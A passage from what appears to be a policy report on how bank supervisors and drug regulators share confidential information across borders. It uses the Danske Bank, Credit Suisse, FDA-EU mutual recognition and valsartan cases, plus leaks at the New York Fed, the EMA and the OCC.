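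Britain and the Netherlands repaid their savers and argued with Iceland for more than four years over who should bear the cost. Icelandic voters rejected two repayment agreements, and in January 2013 the court of the European Free Trade Association ruled in Iceland's favour. Before the crisis, the three governments had not made the kind of loss-sharing agreement that D'Hulster considers necessary. An earlier warning might have given the two host countries more time to protect their savers, but it would also have given them a reason to freeze assets sooner.

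### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Supervisors of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, sent each other warnings for years while suspicious business continued at its Estonian branch. Danske acquired the Estonian business as a subsidiary when it bought the Finnish bank Sampo early in 2007, and turned it into a branch the following year. Between 2007 and 2015, thousands of customers from outside the Baltic states, mostly from Russia and other former Soviet countries, moved about 1,500 billion kroner (€200 billion) through the Estonian office. An inquiry commissioned by Danske found that a large share of these payments was suspicious.

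Under EU law, Estonia's supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon, was responsible for checking the branch's controls against money laundering. Denmark's Financial Supervisory Authority (the Danish FSA) supervised how Danske governed the whole group. The Danish FSA (2019) gave its version of events in a report on its own conduct. Guarascio (2019), in *Supervisors ignored Russian warnings over money laundering at Danske*, described a confidential EBA document that Reuters had seen. Together they give this sequence:

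| Date | From and to | Message | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | Russia's central bank to Denmark and Estonia | Customers are making doubtful transactions worth billions of roubles a month | Denmark asks Danske, which denies any problem, and passes the answer to Estonia |
| October 2009 | Estonia to Denmark | An inspection has found no serious shortcomings | Denmark accepts the finding |
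| January 2012 | Estonia to Denmark | The branch has a worrying number of non-resident customers | Denmark questions Danske twice and provisionally finds its controls satisfactory |
| February 2013 | Russia's central bank to Estonia | Suspicious transactions exceeded $3 billion in 2011 and 2012 | Estonia checks the customers named and finds no significant breaches |
| March 2013 | Estonia to Denmark | Estonia is worried by the Russian list and its own analysis of the customers | Danske refers Denmark to its explanation from the year before |
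| April 2013 | Denmark to Estonia | An inspection may be useful, and Denmark offers to take part | Estonia inspects without Denmark in 2014 and finds major weaknesses |

Both supervisors depended heavily on what the bank told them. The Danish FSA put Estonia's questions to Danske's head office and sent the answers back. The Estonian supervisor asked the branch for documents about the customers on the Russian list. According to the Danish FSA, branch employees had been actively concealing violations from both head office and the Estonian supervisor. Each supervisor could be reassured by the other's conclusions even though both were being deceived.

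At a meeting in 2013, Estonian officials told the branch manager that the bank's internal rules met the legal requirements but that staff also had to follow them in everyday business. The 2014 inspections found that staff were not following the rules and had not made the necessary checks on non-resident customers.

Danish examiners had visited the branch in 2009 and 2011, but only to inspect its lending. They left the supervision of money laundering controls to Estonia, as the law provided. In 2013, business with non-residents earned 99% of the branch's profit before loan losses. Examiners who considered profits, customers and controls together might have asked more questions.

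Danske's managers made matters worse after a colleague in the branch warned them about possible money laundering in December 2013. The Danish FSA says that by early 2014 some executives should have realised that the bank had given supervisors misleading information in 2012 and 2013. The bank did not tell the Danish FSA about the problems it had found. After orders from Estonia in 2015, it closed the department that served most of the non-residents, but it did not start investigating past transactions until autumn 2017.

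The Danish FSA also wrongly reassured the Federal Reserve about Danske. In 2012 the bank was seeking permission to open a branch in New York, and the Federal Reserve was worried about orders the Danish FSA had given it over its controls in Denmark. The Danish FSA responded promptly. In November it wrote a letter, with an English version for the Federal Reserve, that said Danske had complied. The letter relied on information from Danske, and an inspection in 2015 found that the bank had not fully carried out several of the orders.

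#### Who was to blame

The Danish and Estonian supervisors largely agree about which letters they sent but disagree about who should have acted. ERR News' *Finance authority* reports Estonia's position that it passed on its suspicions in 2012. The Danish FSA replies that the Estonian supervisor could have stopped the violations without Danish help. ERR News' *Estonian financial supervision authority rejects blame in Danske case* reports that when the Danish report appeared, the Estonian supervisor questioned whether the people who wrote it were qualified to interpret Estonian law.

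The EBA investigated both authorities. A panel of its chairperson and six other board members drafted a finding that both authorities had broken EU law between 2007 and 2014. According to the draft, as Guarascio quotes it, the two supervisors did not cooperate effectively or act adequately on their own "despite identifiable risk indicators". EBA staff later wrote to the European Commission that the alleged breaches concerned two banking directives and one on money laundering.

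The EBA's Board of Supervisors, on which the heads of national authorities vote, rejected the proposal on 16 April 2019, and the EBA announced the result the next day (EBA, 2019). According to Guarascio, the EBA told the Commission that the national supervisors acknowledged failings but did not think the failings amounted to a breach of EU law. The Danish FSA (2019) treated the vote as a decision that it had broken no rules.

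The vote settled the legal case but is weak evidence that the supervision was good, because the voters were judging two of their colleagues and might face a similar charge themselves. The Danish FSA also had an obvious interest in reaching a favourable verdict in its report. According to both the Danish report and the EBA draft, supervisors received warnings and the business continued for years afterwards.

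Danske differs from BCCI because nobody expected it to fail. A warning about its Estonian customers was unlikely to lead host authorities to seize the bank's cash, so the supervisors had less reason to hide what they knew. Their letters were fairly frank, which fits the theory that supervisors share more readily when their interests are similar.

### Credit Suisse

The crisis management group for Credit Suisse, one of the two largest Swiss banks, included American and British authorities and had been planning for the bank's failure for years. When the bank ran into trouble, the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS, the other large Swiss bank, over one weekend and announced it on 19 March 2023. They did not use the resolution plan that the group had helped to prepare.

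Official reviews, including one the Financial Stability Board published that October, credited this earlier cooperation. The main foreign authorities already knew the plan and the people who would carry it out. A call from Bern or Zurich that weekend would therefore have given them less new information than a first warning, and less reason to act suddenly.

But Credit Suisse was an easy test of whether a home supervisor will give an early warning. Customers had withdrawn more than 100 billion francs in the last quarter of 2022, and newspapers were reporting the bank's difficulties daily. In the example of Tarn, A wants to keep quiet because a warning raises the chance of failure from 30% to 50%. If the public already knows enough to put the chance at 50%, A gains little by staying silent. The cooperation over Credit Suisse shows that prepared authorities can work together in an open crisis,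 but it is weaker evidence of what they would tell each other while a bank's problems were still hidden.

The reviews also recorded gaps, especially for authorities outside the inner group. The Basel Committee had noted the same weakness in 2017, writing that the hosts of smaller offices, such as branches, are often in "the most challenging position" when preparing for a crisis. At the time, more home supervisors were setting up outreach programmes for countries outside the crisis management groups. Hosts outside the groups may have to reassure the public about a bank when they know about its rescue only from the news. Hosts that fear being told last also have the most reason to ring-fence early.

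### Which failures a memorandum or a college can mend

Supervisors may fail to use information because none of them has it, because the one that has it does not send it, or because the recipient does not act on it. Memoranda and colleges help much more with some of these failures than with others.

#### Nobody has the information

A college is useful when its members hold different information about a bank. Tarn's core college discovered the shipping loans this way. BCCI's college also had some success. The minister who opened the Commons debate said the full scale of the fraud began to emerge only when one auditor took over the whole group and the supervisors began to meet.

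Supervisors cannot share information that a bank has hidden from all of them. Sharing can even make a false statement more convincing, as when one supervisor repeats a bank's denial and another takes it for an independent finding. Supervisors could reduce this risk by stating in each letter whether they checked a claim themselves or are passing on what the bank told them. An MoU can require this and provide for joint inspections, which Denmark proposed in 2013.

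Bingham's main recommendations after BCCI were changes to the law rather than to cooperation agreements. He thought the law should forbid group structures that prevent supervisors from seeing the business clearly, and should require auditors to tell the Bank of England what they find. The British government accepted both. In the United States, Congress barred foreign banks from entering the country unless a home supervisor oversees the whole group and the bank agrees to give American supervisors the information they want.

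#### A supervisor has it but does not send it

The Basel Committee found in 2017 that supervisors hesitated over unclear requests. If the law permits disclosure, an MoU can solve that problem by setting a standard form for requests and naming a contact.

These tools help much less when a supervisor understands the request but expects an honest answer to harm its own country. The Federal Reserve had asked the Bank of England a clear question, and even a memorandum as detailed as the one between the ECB and New York's supervisor would have let the Bank refuse to answer.

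Countries can change the incentive by agreeing how to divide losses before anyone knows which bank will fail. They can also rehearse a failure together, so that host countries have a better response to a warning than seizing assets. Crisis management groups provide a place to rehearse, but only for their members.

Another solution is to let a supranational supervisor decide whether to close a bank. In their later paper, Holthausen and Rønde show that this can improve closure decisions even if the supranational supervisor knows less than the national ones. It may misjudge the bank's condition, but it has no reason to give one country's losses more weight than another's. Governments may not want to give up so much control. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) concludes that supranational supervision might be best for some pairs of countries or regions and lighter cooperation for others.

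#### The recipient does not act

A college can make a warning more likely to lead to action. Its members can agree on who will investigate and by when, and ask for the result at the next meeting. Supervisors might have inspected Danske's Estonian branch sooner if they had needed to explain the delay to the other members of a college.

The record gives little reason to rely on supervisory colleges. BCCI's college did little about the auditor's warning in 1989. The Danish FSA says that Danske's college included money laundering at the Estonian branch in its annual risk assessments from 2013 to 2018, with the EBA taking part. Even so, the agency did not learn how large the suspicious business had been until 2017.

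The EU's anti-money-laundering colleges, the first of which date from 2020, have a similar weakness. According to the EBA's *Report on the functioning of AML/CFT colleges in 2024-25* (2025), they are meant to improve supervision as well as exchange information in good time, but they have yet to achieve a key objective, a coordinated response to problems that affect several parts of the same group.

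## How drug regulators share trade secrets and inspection reports

Drug regulators save themselves work by sharing confidential reports. A regulator that trusts a foreign regulator's inspection of a factory need not send its own inspectors. But it has to read the report before relying on the inspection, and a full report may describe how the company makes the drug.

Suppose an American factory makes heart tablets for patients in Ireland. An FDA inspector reports that workers heated the active ingredient for longer than the approved process allows, and that a later purification step might not remove the by-products. The temperature, heating time and purification method are trade secrets. If the FDA blacks them out before sharing the report, the Irish regulator can see that something went wrong but cannot judge whether the tablets are safe.

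### The FDA's two legal powers

By default, the FDA treats communications with a foreign official like communications with any member of the public. When it gives a record to one member of the public, it must normally make the record available to everyone. *Communications with foreign government officials* (2015), section 20.89 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, makes exceptions for foreign agencies that do work similar to the FDA's.

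The main exception covers confidential commercial information. The foreign agency must state in writing that it has the authority to protect the information. It must also promise not to disclose the information without written permission from the company or written confirmation from the FDA that it is no longer confidential. The FDA may then share the information only if the company has agreed, sharing would serve public health, or the recipient is a foreign scientist working at the FDA on a joint review or training programme.

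Only the visiting scientist may see manufacturing trade secrets without the company's permission. The FDA keeps physical control of the papers. The scientist signs a confidentiality commitment and declares that they have no disqualifying financial interest in the industry. EU banking law has a similar arrangement for International Monetary Fund staff.

The FDA last amended section 20.89 in 2000, and FindLaw (2025) lists the same text as current in January 2025. Under this section alone, the FDA could send the Irish regulator the full report on the tablet factory only with the company's written permission.

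In 2012, Congress gave the FDA a second power through section 708(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. The agency may share trade secrets without asking the company, but only with a government that it has certified as having "the authority and demonstrated ability" to protect them. The law does not define demonstrated ability. No one below the Commissioner, the head of the FDA, may make the certification.

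The foreign government must also agree in writing to protect the information until the company permits disclosure or the US government declares a relevant public health emergency. Even then, the FDA may share trade secrets in only two situations:

- **Inspections.** The FDA may share information about a factory inspection if the foreign government has the authority to obtain it in some other way and will use it only for civil regulation.
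- **Dangerous drugs.** The FDA may share other trade secrets in an investigation, or to alert a government that it may need one, if the drug has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

The Irish regulator could therefore receive the full report if it could have got the same details another way, for example by demanding them from the company. It could use the report to block the tablets but not to prosecute the factory's managers.

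The 2012 law also protects some information that foreign regulators send to the FDA about inspections, investigations and dangerous drugs. The FDA need not release it under the Freedom of Information Act if the regulators supplied it voluntarily, on condition of secrecy and under a written agreement. The protection lasts for 36 months unless the agreement specifies another period, though the Act's ordinary exemptions still apply afterwards. The FDA cannot use this protection to withhold information from Congress or to disobey a US court order. Reports from foreign bank supervisors are better protected from the courts.

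### What each side promises

In August 2017 the FDA exchanged confidentiality commitments with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, and the European Commission's health directorate. A drug regulator gives this written commitment before another regulator sends it non-public information. The FDA's website carries both its own commitments and those of the EU bodies.

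| Subject | The FDA's promise | The EU bodies' promise |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | It will publish nothing without written permission from the information's owner or the person it concerns, or an EU statement that the information is no longer confidential | They will rely in good faith on the exceptions in the EU's law on public access to documents |
| Courts and legislators | It will promptly report any demand and try to keep the information from becoming public | They will do the same, but will report a demand only if this would not harm the inquiry, and will first ask the court or parliament for permission |
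| Trade secrets from inspections | It makes no equivalent promise | They will use them only for civil regulation |
| Changes in the law | It will promptly report any that affect its promises | They will do the same |

The EU's 2017 promise on publication is weaker than the one the EMA made in a 2010 letter, which the FDA publishes as *EMA Europe*. In that letter, the EMA said it would not disclose the FDA's information without the FDA's agreement, subject to the requirements of the European Court of Justice. The 2017 promise depends on EU law, but the FDA accepted it even though it was preparing to send more sensitive material. EU law allows the EMA to refuse a request for disclosure to protect commercial interests, inspections or international relations, but some of these exceptions do not apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

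The 2017 wording is probably the more accurate of the two, since the EMA cannot promise to ignore a law that binds it. Although the FDA evidently accepted this wording, it does not clearly meet the American requirement that a foreign government commit to protecting trade secrets until the company agrees to disclosure or the United States declares an emergency.

Both documents state that they do not create "rights and obligations under international or other law". They warn that a disclosure could seriously jeopardise future cooperation, so the main penalty, as under a bank supervisors' memorandum, is that the injured party may stop sending information. The promises cover disclosure but not computer security, and hackers later broke into the EMA.

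#### Passing trade secrets to member states

The EMA coordinates inspections of drug factories, but national regulators carry them out (EMA, *Inspections and compliance*). A full report that stayed at the EMA would not have helped the Irish inspectors in the example. On the day of the announcement, the FDA clarified that it also had to sign a similar commitment with each EU country before it could send full reports to that country's inspectors (Brennan, 2017, *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*). The FDA planned to use the EU's commitment as a template.

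The EU bodies may pass the FDA's trade secrets only to a national regulator that has its own arrangement with the FDA covering the same information. They must promptly tell the FDA when they do, and tell the recipient that the material is a trade secret. Until a country had such an arrangement, the EMA could continue to send that country's regulator confidential FDA information other than trade secrets under an existing cooperation agreement.

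The FDA's Commissioner certified the Maltese regulator separately. In the commitment the FDA publishes as *Malta Medicines Authority*, the regulator promised to protect FDA information that arrived through the EMA or the Commission to the same extent as information that came directly from the FDA. It also promised not to publish the information unless its owner or the person it concerned consented in writing, or the FDA stated that the information was no longer confidential. This second promise was firmer than the one the FDA obtained from the EU bodies.

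The FDA itself checks who will ultimately receive its information, whereas New York's bank supervisor gives the European Central Bank advance consent to pass on the supervisor's information. The FDA's arrangement took longer to set up.

### From redacted reports to mutual recognition

The FDA and the EU have had confidentiality arrangements since 2003 and exchanged further letters in 2005 and 2010. According to *Another Brick in the Wall* (Schwartz, 2017), European regulators for years sent the FDA complete inspection reports but received redacted ones that were of limited use in deciding whether to act against an American factory.

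The law explains part of this imbalance. In its 2010 commitment, the FDA cited only section 20.89 as its authority for sending information to the EMA, and that section did not allow it to send manufacturing secrets without the company's permission. Congress removed that obstacle in 2012, but the FDA did not certify the EU bodies until 2017. Schwartz infers that the agency had been unwilling or unable to certify that European governments could protect the secrets.

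The 2017 commitments made it practical for the FDA and EU regulators to recognise each other's inspections. They had agreed to do this in 1998 but never fully carried it out. The amended agreement covers good manufacturing practice, the rules that factories follow to make medicines of consistent quality.

The FDA first had to confirm that European inspectors worked to a similar standard. Beginning in 2014, it sent experts to observe EU officials auditing the inspectorates of all 28 countries then in the EU (Abdoo, 2019, *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*). It also checked each country's rules on conflicts of interest and arranged the confidentiality commitments.

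EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) lists the dates on which the FDA recognised each country. It recognised France, Italy, Malta and others on 1 November 2017, Germany in June 2019, and Slovakia, the last, on 11 July 2019. The EU had recognised the FDA in June 2017.

#### How much work it has saved

By December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reviewing information from European regulators. EU inspectors had carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had carried out 14 at the EU's. Routine surveillance inspections in the EU fell by 25% in 2019, according to the FDA's annual report on drug quality, quoted in the trade article *MRA*.

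Companies benefit too. Since July 2019 they have not had to retest American-made human medicines on arrival in the EU, provided they verify that the manufacturer made them and carried out the required checks in the United States.

These figures measure work saved rather than safety. The FDA hoped to send the spare inspectors to riskier factories, but counts of deferred inspections cannot show whether it did or whether patients benefited. A committee of the US National Academies found a surprising lack of data on the successes and problems of such agreements worldwide, some of them many years old.

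Inspections across the Atlantic continue. Each side may still inspect in the other's territory at any time, and the agreement does not yet cover human vaccines, medicines made from human plasma, or gene and cell therapies. EU and other European Economic Area authorities issued 160 manufacturing certificates for American sites in 2025, up from 52 in 2021. These figures do not separate products the agreement covers from those it doesn't, so they cannot show how much duplication remains.

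The agreement already covered factories in the EU and the United States, and since October 2025 EU regulators may also rely on FDA inspections in other countries. They decide case by case whether to postpone their own inspection. This could save more work than recognizing inspections within Europe and America, because both sides import medicines made in countries such as India and China. In May 2026 the FDA finished assessing the EU's inspectorates for veterinary medicines, so companies no longer have to retest those medicines on import either.

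In *Q&A on impact of EU-USA Mutual Recognition Agreement on marketing authorisation applications* (2025), the EMA asks companies that want this treatment to submit the FDA's inspection reports with their applications. This route needs no certification because a company can give its own trade secrets to any regulator. The Institute of International Finance proposed a similar route for banks, but drug regulators using this one get an FDA inspector's findings as well as the company's own account.

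### Clusters, Project Orbis and the Access Consortium

Besides sharing finished inspection reports, regulators need to discuss questions that none of them has settled. They do much of this in what the EMA calls clusters, groups of specialists from different regulators who meet regularly to discuss one topic. EMA's *Cluster activities* lists 29 of them. The cancer cluster dates from 2004, and others cover subjects such as vaccines, children's medicines and drug shortages. Most meet every month or every quarter.

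Membership varies by topic. The cluster on medicines for the nervous system has two members, the EMA and the FDA. The cluster on factories that make active ingredients also includes regulators from Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Japan and individual European countries. Its members share their inspection plans and results. China's regulator is not a member, though China has many of these factories.

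The cluster on pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects, links the EMA and the FDA with the Canadian and Japanese regulators. Its terms of reference, EMA's *Pharmacovigilance Cluster* (2026), provide for a call of up to two hours between the monthly meetings of the EMA's safety committee. Members propose topics the week before and agree on about six at most. They tell each other what regulatory action they expect to take before they decide on or announce it. A regulator can then prepare for questions from its own doctors and patients, or point out evidence that the others have missed.

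Members of the cluster write little beyond agendas and short action points, though they may support the discussion with assessment reports they have already written. The cluster has no confidentiality agreement of its own and relies on agreements between each pair of members. An observer needs consent from both the EMA and the FDA, and suitable confidentiality arrangements.

In 2025 the EMA and the FDA added a cluster for early discussion of cancer drugs, sometimes while a company is still testing them on patients. Its terms, published by the EMA, provide for monthly one-hour calls.

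#### Reviewing the same application

Under Project Orbis, which the FDA started in May 2019, regulators review an application for a cancer drug at about the same time. The FDA's *Project Orbis* lists eight partners: Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland. The EMA planned to join as an observer, according to *FDA notes "continued growth" of Orbis collaborative review program* (Eglovitch, 2023).

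The company first signs a separate letter for each regulator, authorising the FDA to share information about that application. It must sign new letters for each later application, such as one to use the drug against another cancer. Because the company consents, the FDA can share manufacturing secrets under section 20.89 without certifying the recipient. Companies have a reason to agree because the project may bring their drugs to market sooner in several countries.

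Partners discuss the application on regular calls, and the FDA shares its analysis of the data. Regulators normally show each other their questions before sending them to the company, so that it does not have to answer three versions of the same question. The FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions* says that each regulator conducts its own review and makes its own decision. In the first review, Canada approved a slightly different use of the treatment than Australia and the United States did.

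Company consent does not remove every obstacle. Pink Sheet's *Project Orbis Nears 30 Approvals In Oncology* reported that drug companies were very interested in adding China to the project, but that tensions between the American and Chinese governments might have put this on indefinite hold. The article also raised the problem of confidentiality.

The regulators of Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland also share reviews through the Access Consortium, which does not include the FDA or the EMA. They can divide an application into parts, and each regulator assesses one part for the whole group. This saves more work than Orbis, in which every regulator does its own review, but requires more trust in the others' judgement. Each country still decides for itself whether to approve the drug.

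### The valsartan contamination

In June 2018 a company that made medicines containing valsartan, a common treatment for high blood pressure, told European regulators that it had found an impurity called NDMA. NDMA belongs to the nitrosamines, a family of chemicals that probably cause cancer in people. The valsartan came from Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese manufacturer that supplied companies around the world.

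The EMA issued an alert on 5 July and the FDA followed about a week later, according to Medical Xpress' *Chinese firm recalls heart drug as US, EU raise concerns* (2018). The European Commission opened a formal review on the day of the EMA's alert. The FDA said in a statement that, shortly after it opened its own investigation, it learned a foreign regulator was considering a recall. It then exchanged findings with European, Canadian and Japanese authorities.

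By September the regulators were working together more closely. The FDA, the EMA and Health Canada announced on the same day that Huahai's valsartan contained a second nitrosamine (Brennan, 2018, *FDA, Health Canada and EMA Spot Second Impurity in Valsartan*). European inspectors finished inspecting the factory that month and found weaknesses in how the company had investigated both impurities. The EMA announced that companies in the EU could no longer use valsartan from the site.

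Health Canada (2018) declared the factory non-compliant on 2 October after reviewing information from a recent inspection. Its notice linked to a document in the FDA's public reading room, so by then Canada could use an American finding that was open to anyone. Confidential channels matter most before a regulator has decided what to publish.

#### Why manufacturing secrets mattered

EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) describes how the EU's medicines regulators responded. They traced the NDMA to a step in which the manufacturer used sodium nitrite to destroy leftover azide. The mixture also contained a solvent that can break down into dimethylamine, which reacts with nitrite to form NDMA.

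Manufacturers of four blood pressure drugs related to valsartan used the same type of reaction, so the EMA's scientific committee asked for test results on those drugs too. Some batches contained NDMA, and the EU widened its review in September 2018. A regulator who received a report without the chemistry would have known that one factory's valsartan was contaminated, but not which other drugs to test.

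The regulators also had to agree on how much nitrosamine impurity to tolerate. In 2019 they created an international steering group to coordinate their actions and discuss recalls and supplies, and in 2020 they added a technical group. The EMA signed confidentiality agreements with other regulators specifically for nitrosamines. A communications group let the regulators read each other's press releases before publication. After the EU told companies to check all their medicines, other regulators launched similar reviews and aligned the deadlines as far as their laws allowed.

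#### What cooperation could not do

The regulators' account is favourable, but they were reviewing their own work. Drug companies agreed with part of it. In EMA's *Overview of comments received on recommendations in report on lessons learnt* (2020), the European trade association EFPIA called the cooperation between regulators a positive aspect of the response and mentioned that different authorities had developed different testing methods. It also asked why the contamination had apparently been identified late. An association of over-the-counter medicine makers supported exchanging sensitive information only between authorities with confidentiality agreements.

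Better sharing would probably not have revealed the contamination before June 2018. Regulators had not recognised nitrosamines as a possible impurity in these drugs, according to EMA's *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt*.

The recalls also caused critical shortages of the affected blood pressure drugs in the EU, although later nitrosamine cases disrupted supplies much less. Regulators had to weigh the small added risk of cancer against the danger of leaving patients without treatment. They had more reason to coordinate because a recall in one country could increase demand for the remaining supplies elsewhere.

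### Where drugs differ from banks

Drug regulators usually share information about a product or a factory, while a supervisory college discusses a whole firm. A finding that a tablet contains the impurity NDMA is narrower than an opinion that a bank's managers are hiding losses, and another laboratory can check the finding. Such findings are therefore easier to share and less damaging if they leak.

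Drug regulators also have less reason than bank supervisors to delay a warning. Tarn may fail in A if C's supervisor ring-fences its branch, but a Canadian recall of contaminated valsartan doesn't make the tablets in American pharmacies more dangerous, and it gives the FDA a reason to recall them too. A country might still try to protect an important exporter or secure scarce supplies for its own patients. But the regulators that cooperated over valsartan were all protecting patients from a factory in another country. They could also send their own inspectors there, while BCCI's supervisors depended on the home regulator in Luxembourg.

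The FDA itself certifies each recipient of trade secrets, whereas bank supervisors throughout the EU can rely on one finding of equivalence by the European Banking Authority. The FDA also requires recipients to have demonstrated that they can keep secrets, which a comparison of laws cannot show. This is sensible, but an agency can hardly demonstrate that ability before someone trusts it with confidential information. The FDA had exchanged less sensitive material with the EU for more than a decade before it certified the EU bodies.

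The greatest difference between drug regulators and bank supervisors may be what they gain from each report they receive. A drug regulator that receives a foreign inspection report can cancel its own inspection trip, while a bank supervisor still has to supervise its own part of the bank. This saving gives drug regulators a reason to put up with years of audits and negotiations over secrecy, even when no crisis is in sight. But it depends on common standards. The FDA could defer inspections because it had already established that European inspectors looked for much the same things as its own.

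## How shared regulatory information leaks, and what follows

When regulators promise each other secrecy, they mostly have deliberate disclosures in mind, such as an answer to a court or a report passed to another agency. Three well-documented leaks happened in other ways. An employee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York emailed documents to a friend, hackers stole files from the European Medicines Agency, and hackers had access to mailboxes at the OCC, an American bank supervisor, for almost two years. Each leak came from a single authority, and cross-border sharing caused none of them. But a report from abroad could have been on the same servers and within reach of the same employees.

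### An employee with a friend at Goldman Sachs

Rohit Bansal examined banks for the New York Fed from 2007 to March 2014 and then joined Goldman Sachs. According to Courthouse News, he began working for a client he had examined months earlier, which the rules on former examiners forbade. Prosecutors said Jason Gross, a former colleague at the New York Fed, sent him confidential information between July and September 2014 (Newsday).

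Inquirer Business' *Goldman Sachs fined $50 million in 'revolving-door' case* reports that Gross emailed the documents to Bansal's personal address. Bansal forwarded them to his work address and to colleagues, sometimes adding that they were highly confidential and should not be passed on. Goldman employees then used some of them to advise the client on a regulatory examination. Wealth Professional's *Two years' probation after man's reputation was "trashed on the internet"* reports that Bansal obtained 35 documents on around 20 occasions.

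The leak lasted about three months, and Goldman itself uncovered it (Protess, 2016). New York State's bank supervisor, the DFS, fined the firm $50 million in 2015. For three years, Goldman also could not take on new consulting work that required the DFS to authorise disclosure of confidential information.

The Federal Reserve (2016) added a penalty of $36.3 million. It found that Goldman's staff had used confidential supervisory information in presentations to win clients, and that the firm had lacked adequate policies and training since at least 2012.

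Both men pleaded guilty to stealing government property. Gross faced up to a year in prison. Bansal received two years' probation, and the Federal Reserve barred him from banking. In April 2022 it also barred Joseph Jiampietro, a former Goldman managing director, who agreed to the ban after nearly six years of proceedings (Federal Reserve, 2022).

American agencies fined Goldman, which had received the documents, even though the documents had come from the New York Fed. They could do so because they regulate Goldman. A foreign supervisor whose report leaked in the same way could not fine the New York Fed. It is unclear whether any bank or foreign supervisor became more guarded with the New York Fed afterwards.

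Some insiders work for a foreign state. Prosecutors said John Rogers, a senior adviser in the Federal Reserve's international finance division from 2010 to 2021, passed confidential information to Chinese intelligence operatives who posed as graduate students. A jury convicted him of lying to investigators about it, and a judge sentenced him to 38 months in prison, according to The Standard's *Ex Federal Reserve adviser sentenced to prison for lying about China ties* (2026).

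His division works on economic research and policy, so the case doesn't show that bank examination reports reached China. But prosecutors said the leak went on for years. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve's inspector general reported that the central bank had failed to keep critical economic information from "foreign adversaries" (Campbell (2026), in *Fed officials mishandled sensitive information*).

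### Stolen and altered vaccine documents

The EMA disclosed a cyberattack in December 2020, while it was evaluating the first COVID-19 vaccines. It told Pfizer and BioNTech that intruders had accessed documents from their vaccine submission, which were stored on one of its servers (Security Affairs, *EMA*). Moderna also acknowledged that the intruders had accessed documents about its vaccine (Mezher 2021, *Cyberattack*). The EMA found that the attack had affected only one computer application, but that application held papers from several competing companies.

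Some of the documents appeared online in January. They included confidential emails from November about evaluating the vaccines. The EMA said the perpetrators had altered some of the emails before publishing them "in a way which could undermine trust in vaccines".

Altered documents are especially awkward for a regulator, because it may have to release a confidential original to prove that a published email was changed. If the email came from a foreign regulator, the EMA would need that regulator's permission first, while the altered version was already circulating.

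The dates of the stolen emails give a rough idea of how quickly the EMA discovered the theft. The intruders can only have taken the emails after they were written, so at least part of the theft took place within weeks of the disclosure. The dates do not show when the intruders first got in. Digital Health reported that the agency was still notifying additional affected organisations in January.

After the breach, vaccine makers could hardly send the EMA less information while they waited for its approval. Foreign regulators had more choice, but the FDA made no lasting break with the EMA and has since extended their cooperation. The FDA may have judged that one breach did not outweigh the benefit of having fewer inspections to do.

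### Twenty-one months in a regulator's mail

Hackers had access to the OCC's email from about May 2023 until February 2025. They used a service account (one meant for software rather than a person) that had an administrator's power to open other people's mailboxes. According to SecurityWeek, they compromised 103 accounts. Four financial trade associations put the number of emails at about 148,000 in a letter to the US Treasury (SIFMA, 2025).

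The OCC learned of the intrusion from Microsoft, which hosted the mailboxes and warned the agency of unusual activity on 11 February 2025. The OCC shut off the account the next day, according to its letter to bank chief executives (OCC, 2025).

Finding out what the hackers had seen took much longer. In its first public notice, on 26 February, the OCC reported "no indication of any impact to the financial sector at this time". On 8 April it told Congress that the emails contained highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks. Some banks learned how serious the breach was only from a press report that month, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025).

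Besides their accounts, banks regularly give the OCC reports on their computer defences and known weaknesses, which a hacker could use to plan another attack. They also pass on the contents of National Security Letters, secret government demands for information, which can reveal the targets of terrorism and espionage investigations. In mid-April the OCC still had not told banks whether the stolen emails included any of this.

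JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically. Bank of America did the same, according to a newspaper report cited by Banking Dive. Citigroup, which was under closer OCC supervision than its peers at the time, continued to share information electronically. A Banking Dive source said the bank had never sent classified information by email.

The OCC's examiners inside the banks kept their access, so the banks had closed one channel but had not refused supervision. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, still told Robertson and colleagues that the pause signalled a "fundamental breakdown" of the agency's authority to examine banks. The agency also sent mixed instructions. According to SIFMA, some examiners kept asking for sensitive data through the usual channels after many firms had disconnected.

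The hackers had reached the mailboxes of international banking supervisors (Fortune, 2025). Those mailboxes probably contained correspondence with foreign authorities, although the OCC's announcements do not mention any. The reports of reduced sharing concern banks rather than foreign supervisors, but a foreign supervisor that had become more cautious would have had little reason to say so.

### Leaks by foreign partners

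The Basel Committee found that members of supervisory colleges had occasionally broken confidentiality agreements, but there is little other public evidence about authorities leaking information they received from abroad. Both sides have reason to keep such a leak quiet. The authority that shared the information usually still needs information from its partner, and the partner wants other authorities to keep trusting it. If several authorities hold the same report, the one that shared it may not even know which of them leaked it. The lack of named cases is therefore weak evidence that partners keep shared information confidential.

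A bank was responsible for one leak that did cross a border. In December 2021, while transferring an employee to an overseas affiliate, the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China gave the affiliate confidential supervisory information, which the affiliate disclosed to a foreign regulator. The branch had asked the American agencies for permission, but they had not yet decided, according to Jenner & Block's *NYDFS and the Federal Reserve Board Penalize Bank for Unauthorized Disclosures*. After discovering the breach, the branch waited two weeks to report it.

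The Federal Reserve (2024) fined the bank about $2.4 million. The DFS fined it $30 million, though that penalty also covered backdated records. No partner authority had broken a promise, and the regulator that received the information might have obtained it by asking the American agencies. But because the information came through the bank, those agencies could not set conditions on its use.

### What each new recipient adds

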